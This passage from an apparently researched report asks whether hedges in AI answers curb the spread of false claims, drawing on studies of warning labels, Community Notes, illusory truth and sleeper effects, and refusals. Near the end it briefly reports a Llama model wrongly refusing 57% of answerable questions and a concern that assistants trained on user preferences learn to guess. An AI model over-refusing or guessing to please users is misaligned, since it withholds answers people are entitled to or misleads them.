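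The tram example used invented repetition rates of 30% for people who believe the claim and 5% for people who doubt it. Suppose that, at those rates, a hedged answer leaves 42% of its readers believing the claim. If 60% would have believed a flat statement, the hedge cuts repetition from 20% to about 15.5%. If the users had brought the rumour themselves and only 20% of them believed it, the same hedged answer would raise belief to 42% and repetition from 10% to about 15.5%. In the second case, a correct "no" would be better than a hedge, and giving no answer might be too.

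| Condition | Expected effect of a hedge on sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user would otherwise have read a confident version and believed it | Lower | Tested by Stavrova and colleagues, with research findings of unknown truth |
| The user does not notice the hedge, already doubts the claim, or repeats it for amusement | Little or none | Not tested with hedges; Nahar and colleagues' null result concerns a general warning |
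| The user brought the claim and thought it unlikely | Raise | Two headlines in DeVerna and colleagues; trust fell in He and colleagues |
| The assistant hedges true claims more often than false ones, and users have learned this | Raise | Not tested |
| The hedge makes repeating the claim less risky for the user | Raise, with the hedge attached | Not tested |

The risk to the user in the last row can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the user's belief that the claim is true, B the benefit of having told people something true, and C the cost of having told them something false. The user repeats the claim if

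p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If being wrong costs twice as much as being right gains, the user needs to be more than 67% sure. Someone who is 60% sure after a flat statement therefore says nothing. A hedge might lower that to 45%, but it also gives the user something to say, such as "ChatGPT wasn't certain, but apparently the tram goes round a plague pit." If that wording cuts the cost of being wrong to half the benefit of being right, the user needs only 33% and tells the story.

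Repeating a claim with its hedge does less harm because hearers also learn that the claim is uncertain. If every user in the tram example kept the hedge, r could rise from 0.20 to 0.33 before hedging produced more false beliefs than a flat statement. If every user dropped it, any rise above 0.20 would produce more false beliefs.

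## Warning labels on social media posts

If the woman in the tram example posted the plague-pit story on a social network, the platform could attach a warning label. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) gives a typical wording: "False Information. Checked by independent fact-checkers." She couldn't remove the label, and if a friend reposted her post, the friend's followers would usually see the label too. A hedge in an AI answer is ordinary text, so anyone who repeats the claim can leave the hedge out.

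In the formula for false beliefs, k is therefore close to 1 when people repost a labelled post, but zero when someone types the story into a new post or repeats it in conversation. Platforms can label some of the copies. For example, X (formerly Twitter) automatically adds the note from one post to other posts with the same image or link, according to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025).

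Professional fact-checkers or other users label a post after checking its claim, often when many people have already seen the post. An AI assistant writes its hedge along with the claim and may not have checked it.

### Effects on belief and sharing

A 2023 review by Martel and Rand, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, by amounts that depend on the content and on how the platform implements the label. The same researchers then pooled 21 of their own experiments, with 14,133 participants, in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024). Ten of the experiments asked people how accurate headlines were, and eleven asked whether they would share them (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024). Each person saw 12 to 36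 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones, and the others saw no warnings.

The warnings lowered belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 20% of people would have shared a headline, about 15% would share it with a warning. In the tram example, the same reductions would cut false beliefs among hearers from 1,000 to about 545 if people always repeated the warning with the claim, and to about 753 if they never did. These estimates are rough because participants rated headlines and didn't share anything.

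Warning labels had less effect on people who most distrusted fact-checkers, but still reduced their belief in the labeled posts by 12.9% and their willingness to share them by 16.7%. Martel and Rand, like Costello and colleagues, suggest that concern for reputation may be one reason. Even people who think little of fact-checkers may not want to be seen sharing a post that fact-checkers have rejected. A hedge in an AI answer probably prompts less of this caution, because people who hear the claim from the user usually don't see the hedge.

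Labels that describe how an image was made also have some effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with labelled posts containing AI-generated images. Belief in the claim the image implied fell by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and intention to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11. The fall in sharing is somewhat smaller than the 0.22 difference Stavrova and colleagues found between hedged and emphatic posts. Effects on a real platform may be smaller. Tubefilter (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI labels did not significantly change engagement with posts.

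Warnings can also change what people write in response to a post. In a 2026 randomised trial, *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, researchers showed people false posts about cancer with one of two kinds of prompt or none. Seventy people in the group without prompts would have commented to agree with a post, compared with 28 and 20 in the groups with prompts. Similar numbers would have commented to disagree (76 without prompts, 65 and 72 with them). The prompts seem to have discouraged endorsements without producing more objections.

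### "False", "disputed" and "unverified"

The warnings in Martel and Rand's experiments told people that fact-checkers had rejected a claim. Labels that express doubt without giving a verdict are more like hedges than these warnings are.

Facebook and Twitter both used the word "disputed" in their warning labels and later dropped it. Facebook said the tags were ineffective and worried that they would backfire, while Twitter switched to labels such as "misleading" to give more context. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022), in *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, tested the word on 318 Americans, who each rated ten true headlines, ten false headlines and ten false headlines tagged "This claim has been disputed".

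People believed the tagged and untagged false headlines about equally (p = .77). They were less willing to share the tagged ones by 0.11 standard deviations, but this was not significant either (p = .22). The drop in willingness to share was significant among Democrats (0.20), with no detectable change among Republicans. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 or more, and it compared tagged headlines with different untagged ones, so it could have missed a small effect.

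*Real solutions for fake news?* (2020), a larger experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, found that "Disputed" lowered belief in false headlines, but "Rated false" lowered it more. "Disputed" may be weak because it doesn't explain who disagrees or why. Readers who distrust whoever they think applied the tag may even take it as a recommendation. PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* describes an experiment in which such tags on Donald Trump's tweets backfired among Trump voters and left Biden voters largely unaffected. An assistant's "I'm not sure" should be less prone to this problem, since the doubt comes from the source of the claim and not from an opponent.

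TikTok's "unverified" label resembles the hedge "I found no source for this". TikTok introduced it in February 2021 for videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not confirm. A banner on the video reads "Caution: video flagged for unverified content", and anyone who tries to share it sees the question "Are you sure you want to share this video?" According to Northeastern University, the "cancel" button is red and the "share anyway" button is transparent.

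Hernandez, a TikTok product manager, reported that viewers in the company's test shared labeled videos at a 24% lower rate and that likes fell by 7%. The figures come from TikTok and Irrational Labs, the firm that helped design the prompt. Irrational Labs compared the result with a control group, but its agreement with TikTok limited what it could publish. Hernandez doesn't report the number of viewers or a margin of error.

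The test also can't show how much of the effect came from the wording, because TikTok introduced the banner, the question and the prominent "cancel" button together. The question appeared only when people pressed share, so the smaller fall in likes may be closer to the effect of the banner alone. In that case, most of the 24% fall in shares came from interrupting people as they were about to share. Assistants don't normally do this, and a user who reads a hedge when the answer appears may not repeat the claim until hours later.

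The source of a warning may also matter. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* describes the earlier evidence as mixed, but in one experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, warnings attributed to fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than warnings attributed to news media, the public or AI. The AI warnings in that experiment were about other people's stories, and people may take an AI's warning more seriously when it is about the AI's own answer.

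| Wording | What it conveys | Effect on belief | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' warning on false headlines (Martel and Rand) | Someone checked the claim and rejected it | Down 27.6% | Intention down 24.7% |
| "Disputed" (Lees and colleagues) | Someone disagrees | No detectable change | No detectable change overall; lower among Democrats |
| "Unverified", with a question before sharing (Hernandez) | Checkers could not confirm the claim | Not reported | Observed shares down 24%, by the company's account |
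| AI-generated (*Labeling AI-generated media online*) | How the image was made | Down 0.21 and 0.25 SD | Intention down 0.15 and 0.11 SD |

Facebook has also used the label "missing context". None of these experiments tested it, but some evidence suggests that supplying the context works better than saying it is missing. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises a study in which Twitter's labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although well-explained warnings could reduce interactions. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), people trust a note that explains what is wrong with a post more than a bare flag such as "Checked by fact-checkers".

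Vagueness in the claim itself may not be enough to discourage sharing. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a 2026 study of Chinese readers, found that vagueness about a claim's source or numbers did not predict whether people were willing to share it. Readers were less willing to share claims they recognised as false. The researchers also asked people to judge accuracy, which may have made them more careful than usual.

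### How X decides which notes to display

The best evidence on actual sharing comes from Community Notes, a system in which X users write short explanatory notes on misleading posts. Other users rate how helpful each note is, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

To measure this, X fits a model to all the ratings, as Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains:

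Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous a rater usually is, and f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints. f_n is the note's position on the same scale, and i_n is the helpfulness that viewpoints don't explain. If only raters on one side of the scale like a note, the product f_u × f_n accounts for most of the support and i_n stays low. X generally displays a note when i_n reaches 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

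The model also holds back notes with few ratings, by treating each note as if it began with about nine neutral ratings. Laprevotte shows that a note with k ratings needs

average surplus rating ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ k)

where the surplus is how much higher people rated the note than the rest of the model predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. With nine ratings the surplus must be about 0.80, and with fifty only about 0.47. This keeps a small coordinated group from pushing a note through, but it also makes good notes wait. X displays about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared.

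### Reposts before and after a note

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which users had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the control's reposts, likes, replies and views before the note appeared matched those of the noted post. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after that point. As a check, they pretended each note had arrived an hour early and found no effect in that hour.

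After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than their controls over the next 48 hours. They gained only 13.5% fewer views, so notes mainly changed what people did after seeing a post. Over the whole life of the posts, reposts fell by only 11.6%. Together, the two repost figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimated a larger effect of 62.0% from 237,677 posts and their reposts. It compared changes over time in posts with and without displayed notes, which assumes both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Its monthly estimates for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%, so the two methods roughly agree. Notes also doubled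 the odds that users deleted their misleading posts.

These figures are for total reposts, whereas r is the share of people who repeat a claim. X's own randomised test is closer to r, and found that notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. A reduction of that size compounds as a post spreads. If the label is visible at each step and each person is 30% less likely to repost, the number of reposts at the second step falls by about half (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51). Slaughter and colleagues found that noted posts spread through shorter chains of reposts than similar posts of the same size.

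The effect of a hedge does not compound in this way if users drop the hedge the first time they repeat the claim. The formula for false beliefs counts only the first people to hear the claim, so it probably understates the advantage of a warning that stays attached.

The shorter chains also suggest that notes have more influence on people who don't follow the post's author. Slaughter and colleagues propose that followers may share the author's views or feel more loyalty to someone they know. By the same reasoning, a caveat might matter less to the woman's four friends than to strangers who read her story online.

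### Late notes and missing notes

Notes that appeared early were associated with much larger reductions. The table divides the noted posts into four equal groups by speed.

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

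Among the posts that got their notes latest, views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected and replies were 27.0% higher. A very late note may therefore draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examined misleading tweets before and after X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. Retweets and likes of these tweets did not fall significantly after either date. Delay helps to explain this result, which is consistent with the later studies of individual posts. Notes can halve the further spread of a post and still have little effect on total engagement if they arrive late and cover few posts.

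Labels, like hedges, can only work where they appear. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5% of those on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram. If each note reduced total reposts by the 11.6% that Slaughter and colleagues found, notes would have prevented about 2.4% of the reposts of the debunked posts on X and about 0.3% on Instagram. Notes on health claims are no more likely than other notes to pass the rating stage. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that raters found only 10.1% of them helpful enough to display.

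Receiving a note doesn't seem to make people post more carefully either. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. Neither the total number of posts nor the number of misleading posts changed significantly. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand posted 10.2% more afterwards.

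### Labelling on the main platforms in late 2026

X relies on Community Notes. Since July 2025, it has let users submit notes written by AI systems, which human raters judge like any other notes. This produces more notes, but the shortage of ratings remains.

Meta has ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and now uses a version of X's system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) cites the company's figures of 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and points out that they are weak evidence of effectiveness. Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes. It told Mantzarlis that it labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did. That claim and the 3% figure for Instagram can both be true if users write notes about different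 posts from the ones that AFP checks.

Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. It wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

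YouTube and TikTok are testing similar notes. TikTok also labels AI-generated videos, but Tubefilter reports an estimate that more than half of the posts recommended to new accounts are low-effort AI videos.

### Effects on posts without a label

Labelling some false posts could make people trust unlabelled false posts. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues described this "implied truth effect" in 2020. According to Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation*, people judged all the other content more accurate, whether it was true or false. They seem to assume that someone has checked the unlabelled posts too.

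In one of the experiments, people looked at true and false headlines and decided which they would consider sharing. Those who saw no labels would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group, which saw "FALSE" stamped on some of the false headlines, would have shared 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones. A third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamped on some true headlines, would have shared only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, probably because a missing stamp no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

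Whether the "FALSE" stamps do more good than harm depends on coverage. If c is the share of false headlines with a stamp, people share fewer false headlines overall only when

16.1 × c + 36.2 × (1 − c) < 29.8

which requires c to be above about 32%. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about 25% of their wrong answers. The threshold isn't a firm one, because people who see fewer labels may draw weaker conclusions from their absence. Clayton and colleagues found no implied truth effect at all. In their experiment, tags on some headlines did not change belief in the untagged ones.

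A much smaller effect would cancel the benefit of hedging. In the tram example, hedging a quarter of the false claims cuts false beliefs from 1,000 to about 923 if the hedge survives one retelling in three. If those hedges also led users to repeat the unhedged false claims 22% of the time instead of 20%, the gain would disappear.

No published experiment appears to have been designed to test the implied truth effect with an assistant that hedges some answers and states others flatly. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Poelitz and colleagues allow a comparison, but their results conflict. The effect is plausibly stronger for assistants than for platforms. Many people know that nobody checks most social media posts, so a missing label means little. An assistant writes both the hedged and the unhedged sentences, so a reader can reasonably take a flat statement as a sign of confidence.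 But at the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues found, a reader who gave an answer a 50% chance of being right should raise it to only about 54% on seeing no hedge.

Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for the effect on X because they had data only on posts for which someone had proposed a note. The benefits that they and others measured therefore don't account for any harm from false posts that nobody challenged.

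Warnings can also reduce belief in true information. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles on social media, without marking any headline. It lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes a test of three strategies against misinformation that also made people more suspicious of authentic information. The fixed notice in Nahar and colleagues' chatbot experiment did not significantly lower ratings of true answers, so this side effect may depend on how alarming the warning is. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also cites research in which false labels, maliciously attached to authentic posts, made those posts less credible.

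### Labels as a guide to hedges in AI answers

The label experiments support one part of the case for hedging, since people become less willing to share a claim when they see doubt about it, even if they distrust whoever expresses the doubt. However, the firmest results come from warnings that a claim is false. The label "disputed" is closer to a hedge and had weaker effects, and the result for "unverified" comes from a company's account of a test that also changed the share button. A reduction in sharing of about a quarter is therefore better read as the upper end of what a hedge might achieve than as a forecast.

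An assistant's hedge reaches the user before they can repeat the claim, whereas most of the reposts in Slaughter and colleagues' data happened before the note appeared. A weak hedge could therefore prevent more repetition than a strong label that arrives a day later. The average note cut reposts by 11.6% over the life of a post, so a hedge that cut sharing by 15% from the start would prevent more reposts.

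A hedge loses its advantage once the user leaves it out, whereas the platform keeps a label attached to a post however often people share it. The evidence on labels can help to estimate r1, the share of users who repeat a hedged claim, and perhaps b1, the share of hearers who believe a claim that still has its hedge. It can't help to estimate k, because people who share a labelled post can't remove the label.

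## What people remember once the caveat fades

A hedge in an AI answer usually appears once, so it can affect what the user repeats later only if the user remembers it. The woman in the tram example told her friends about the plague pit the same evening. Had she waited two weeks, she might have remembered the pit but forgotten that the assistant was unsure. The experiments on hedged answers recorded people's reactions in a single sitting, so their results may not apply to stories told after a delay.

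Psychologists have studied delayed belief since the 1940s, though mostly with trivia, news and persuasive messages rather than AI answers.

### Repetition and the feeling of truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments on the effect, by Hasher and colleagues. Participants judged true and false statements, then judged a mix of repeated and new ones two and four weeks later. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, even when those statements were false.

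Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies of whether repetition makes claims seem truer, with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the possibility that small studies with weak results went unpublished, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If belief follows a bell curve and half of people would believe a claim on first reading, about 64% would believe it after repetition. The effect for news headlines was smaller, at 0.17 standard deviations, which would raise belief from 50% to about 57%.

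The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to read and people mistake that ease for truth. The effect of repetition was about as large for false statements as for true ones, and it did not depend on hearing the same words again. The effect size was 0.46 when the second rating followed immediately and 0.25 after more than a week, but the difference was not clear once Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, note that the effect can last a month.

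An assistant can easily repeat a claim in one conversation, for example in the answer and again in a summary. Repetition may also affect r, the share of users who pass the claim on. Ye and colleagues cite research in which seeing false headlines repeatedly made people more willing to share them.

The effect almost disappeared (0.10) when people judged whether a statement was true as they first read it, compared with 0.42 when they did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was, and 0.47 when they simply read or listened. A hedge might help by prompting that early judgement, but research cited by Ye and colleagues suggests the protection wears off after about two days.

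An advance warning that some statements might be false, much like the general warnings on chatbots, made no detectable difference. A blunter warning may do more. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* cites an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which the illusory-truth effect shrank substantially after participants learned that a large share of the statements had been false.

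### Doubtful wording after two days

Most of the statements in these studies carried no sign of whether they were true. Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019) tested something closer to a hedged answer in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*. In four studies, participants read statements with qualifiers such as "likely" or "improbable", and two days later rated the truth of those statements alongside new ones. They rated the qualified statements as more likely to be true than the new ones, even when every qualifier cast doubt on its statement and some were as strong as "impossible".

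Three further studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifier. Stanley and colleagues think it arose because the statements had become easier to read. If so, someone who reads "it's improbable that the tram avoids a plague pit" on Monday may find the claim more believable on Wednesday than someone who never read it.

Ye and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared kinds of cue. Qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" reduced the illusory truth effect by 0.57 standard deviations, enough to cancel it. Telling people which statements were false after they had read them all reduced it by 1.12. Labels had no reliable effect. These figures each come from five to seven effect sizes, and Ye and colleagues urge caution about them.

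The results may differ because of timing. Ye and colleagues combined all delays when they compared cues, whereas Stanley and colleagues always waited two days. A hedge could therefore lower belief on the day someone reads it but have little influence by the end of the week. Nobody seems to have tested this with an assistant's own hedges.

### When doubt fades faster than the claim

People sometimes remember a claim but not the reason to doubt it. In *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news*, Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) showed people real and fake headlines, then fact-checked headlines that corrected the fake ones, and then tested what they remembered. In the first experiment, 93 students completed all three stages in about an hour. Across three experiments, people were better at remembering the correct details and judging accuracy when they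 could recall both the fake headline and its correction.

That is a correlation, and people who remember corrections may have better memories in general. The corrections also supplied the true detail, whereas a hedge usually gives readers nothing to remember in place of the plague pit.

If the doubt fades faster than the claim, a message can become more persuasive with time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A simple formula shows how it could work:

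Net influence after t weeks = C × 2^(−t/c) − D × 2^(−t/d)

The claim raises belief by C points on a 100-point scale, and the hedge lowers it by D points. The claim's influence halves every c weeks and the hedge's every d weeks. The table uses the invented values C = 30, D = 20, c = 4 and d = 1.

| Time since reading | Influence of the claim | Influence of the hedge | Net influence of the hedged claim |
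|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| 1 week | +25.2 | −10 | +15.2 |
| 2 weeks | +21.2 | −5 | +16.2 |
| 4 weeks | +15 | −1.3 | +13.8 |

With these values, the hedged claim is more persuasive after two weeks than on the day people first see it. After four weeks, it is almost as persuasive as an unhedged claim that is also four weeks old.

Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found a larger delayed rise in persuasion when the arguments and the reason for discounting them had both made a strong first impression. The rise was also larger among people more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. An assistant should therefore probably put "I'm not certain" before the claim, although OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also allowed a qualifier at the end of the answer.

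Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues tested the effect with headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!". They presented the work at a 2022 conference as *The Immediate Suppression and Delayed Persuasion of Health Information*, and Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, describes the five experiments they later published. In one, 503 people rated headlines about COVID-19 and believed the "Shocking!" versions less than the plain ones. When they rated the headlines again 54 days later, without the opening word, their belief in the "Shocking!" headlines had risen. The same happened after two weeks in other experiments, and both the early drop and the later rise were of medium size.

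In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues reminded some people of the original headline, including "Shocking!", and belief still rose, which suggests that removing the word was not the only cause. This fits the finding by Stanley and colleagues that remembering the qualifier made little difference. The headlines were all true and the participants were all Chinese. "Shocking!" also makes a headline look unreliable without saying that it is doubtful, so it is only a rough stand-in for a hedge.

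### Corrected stories and insinuations

A claim can keep influencing people who know it is wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) measured it without any delay in *Learning From False Stories*. They asked 1,500 people to guess what percentage of analysts had rated each of four invented companies positively. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, alone or with a short supporting story, and then learned whether the verdict was about that company or a different one.

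A verdict about a different company should not have affected people's guesses, but it moved them by about 1 percentage point on its own and by 4.2 points with a story. The difference disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone, but remained when people knew from the start that the information was irrelevant. About a third of the difference came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

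These shifts are small, but the participants were paid for accuracy and had just learned that the information was worthless. "I'm not certain" is a much weaker warning. The plague pit is also a vivid story, so a user may remember it longer than a doubtful date or number.

An assistant can also leave an impression without making a claim, such as by asking, "Could the line have bent to avoid a plague pit?" The evidence on questions is mixed. Ye and colleagues cite research in which repetition did not reliably increase belief in headlines phrased as questions, but *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* cites evidence that a misleading headline has lingering effects even when the article corrects it.

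People can also absorb an insinuation from a source they distrust. PsyPost's *Neurocognitive study finds emotional news impacts social judgments* describes an experiment in which people judged fictitious people after reading headlines about them. Negative headlines affected these judgements whether or not participants considered the outlet credible, and brain recordings showed a stronger response to negative headlines than to neutral ones, even from distrusted outlets. *Illusory implications* argues that coming across an idea may also change people's minds about other things it implies. In the last of Zhou's experiments, belief in related statements that did not appear in the headline also fell at first and then rose. A user might therefore forget the plague pit and still believe that there are graves under the old hospital.

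The table sorts the main studies by how the researchers marked the claim.

| Marking | Study | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly none | Ye and colleagues | None to several months | Repeated claims rated truer by 0.37 SD |
| False, with a correction | Kemp and colleagues | About an hour in the first experiment | Better accuracy judgements when people recalled the correction |
| Irrelevant | Musolff and colleagues | None | Guesses still moved by 4.2 points with a story, about 1 without |
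| Looks unreliable | Zhou and colleagues | Two weeks to 54 days | Belief fell at first, then rose |
| Doubtful, from "improbable" to "impossible" | Stanley and colleagues | Two days | Rated truer than new statements |

Only Stanley and colleagues attached words of doubt to a claim and waited days before asking about it. Their word "improbable" is also stronger than most hedges in AI answers.

If a hedge's effect disappears with time, the tram example has to account for when people tell the story. Suppose half of the 1,000 users tell it within a day or so and the other half only weeks later, when the hedge no longer affects them and none of them passes it on. If the early half keep the hedge in one retelling out of three, there would be about 847 false beliefs among hearers instead of 693, the same as if the assistant had hedged the claim for only half of the users.

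### Removing the doubtful parts of an answer

If an assistant leaves out the plague pit, the user has no false claim to remember or repeat later. Users might still resent the gap or trust the assistant less. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 employees of one company, who played journalists checking biographies written by ChatGPT. About 43% of the claims in the biographies were wrong, and human annotators had identified which ones.

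Each participant read four biographies and judged whether a statement about each person was correct. Some saw the original text. Others saw the wrong parts highlighted, the correct parts highlighted, the wrong parts replaced by "[..]", or the wrong parts made vague. In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Everyone could open the person's Wikipedia page.

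| Version of the answer | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Readers trusted the versions with errors removed or made vague significantly more than any other version. They also made significantly more correct judgements with these two versions than when the errors were highlighted, but not significantly more than with the original text. They did not rate the shortened answers as significantly less complete, perhaps because they had never heard of the people in the biographies.

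None of the versions significantly changed how often people opened Wikipedia. People who saw the errors highlighted opened it least often, the opposite of what a warning should do, but with about 30 people per group that may be chance.

The extra trust was deserved because annotators had found the errors, so no true claims were removed with them. An assistant that relied on its own doubts would miss some errors and remove some correct facts. Users might then place the same extra trust in the errors that remained. Do and Geyer did not test memory or sharing either.

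Making a claim vague also has a risk that the biographies didn't show. "The engineers wanted to avoid something under the hospital" is less specific than the plague pit story, but it still hints at a false reason, and friends who hear it may fill in the rest.

### Saying "I can't answer"

An assistant with only one answer, and a doubtful one, can't just leave out the doubtful part, so it has to decline. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports how 599 Americans reacted to such refusals. Each person read 18 questions with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. One group saw equal numbers of true and false answers. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, either without a reason or with one such as conflicting information.

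People were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When there were two refusals, adding a reason raised their score from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When there were four, a reason raised the score only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant.

Despite this dislike, the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the system overall, including its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness (p = .698). But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system 0.41 points higher when it never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

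In this experiment, refusing some questions did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate (p = .791). Refusals therefore showed no sign of the implied truth effect, in which warning labels on some claims can make unlabeled false claims more believable.

Nahar and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on people's preference for a false answer over none may learn to guess. This preference gives some experimental support to the argument in *The Polite Liar*, although the participants were rating their own satisfaction, not training a model.

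### Users who look elsewhere

A user who gets no answer may search the web or ask another chatbot. Nahar and colleagues did not measure this, and Do and Geyer found no significant change in visits to the one source they provided. If users look elsewhere, the effect depends on what they find.

In the tram example, each user who receives the story as plain fact leads on average to one false belief among hearers (0.20 × 10 × 0.5 = 1). Suppose the assistant declines, 400 of the 1,000 users search for the reason, and half of those find the legend stated as fact. Hearers would then form 200 false beliefs, compared with 693 if the assistant gives the hedged story. Declining would be worse only if more than 693 users found the legend stated as fact elsewhere. That is possible for a popular local legend, but most users would have to search.

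An AI also can't keep a false claim out of the conversation if the user has already raised it. In that case, correcting the claim is better than ignoring it, and the research that Ye and colleagues review suggests that repeating a false claim to correct it rarely strengthens belief in it.

### The true claims that omission loses

An assistant doubts some true claims as well as false ones. If it doubts 100 claims and leaves them all out, it might remove 40 false claims and 60 true ones.

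To compare this with hedging, suppose 100 users each receive one of the claims, and true and false claims spread at the rates in the tram example.

| What the assistant does | False beliefs among hearers | True beliefs among hearers |
|---|---|---|
| States every claim flatly | 40 | 60 |
| Hedges every claim, hedge kept one time in three | 28 | 42 |
| Hedges every claim, and a fifth of users check and find the right answer | 22 | 45 |
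| Leaves every claim out | 0 | 0 |

Hedging without any checking prevents 12 false beliefs and loses 18 true ones. Omission prevents 40 and loses 60. In both cases, the price of preventing one false belief is 1.5 true ones, so the choice depends on how much worse a false belief is than a true belief is good. If p is the probability that a doubtful claim is true, H the harm of a false belief and G the good of a true one, omission is better than a flat statement when

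H / G > p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.6, the threshold is 1.5. The assistant should leave the claims out if the ratio is higher and state them flatly if it is lower. On these numbers, a hedge that reduces the spread of true and false claims by the same proportion is never the best choice.

Checking changes this, because in the third row the users who check drop the false claims and repeat the true ones as readily as if the assistant had stated them without a hedge. Hedging is then the best of the three when a false belief does about 0.8 to 2.0 times as much harm as a true one does good. This case is optimistic, because visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

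In practice, many true claims can be lost. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. A user loses little if an assistant stays silent about a local legend, but may lose a great deal if it withholds a doubtful but true warning about a drug.

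The numbers in the hedged rows also depend on users repeating the claims before their doubt fades. If users repeat them later, the 28 false beliefs and 42 true ones in the second row rise back towards 40 and 60. The zeros in the last row don't change unless users find the claims elsewhere.

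## Whether the hedge survives when people retell the claim
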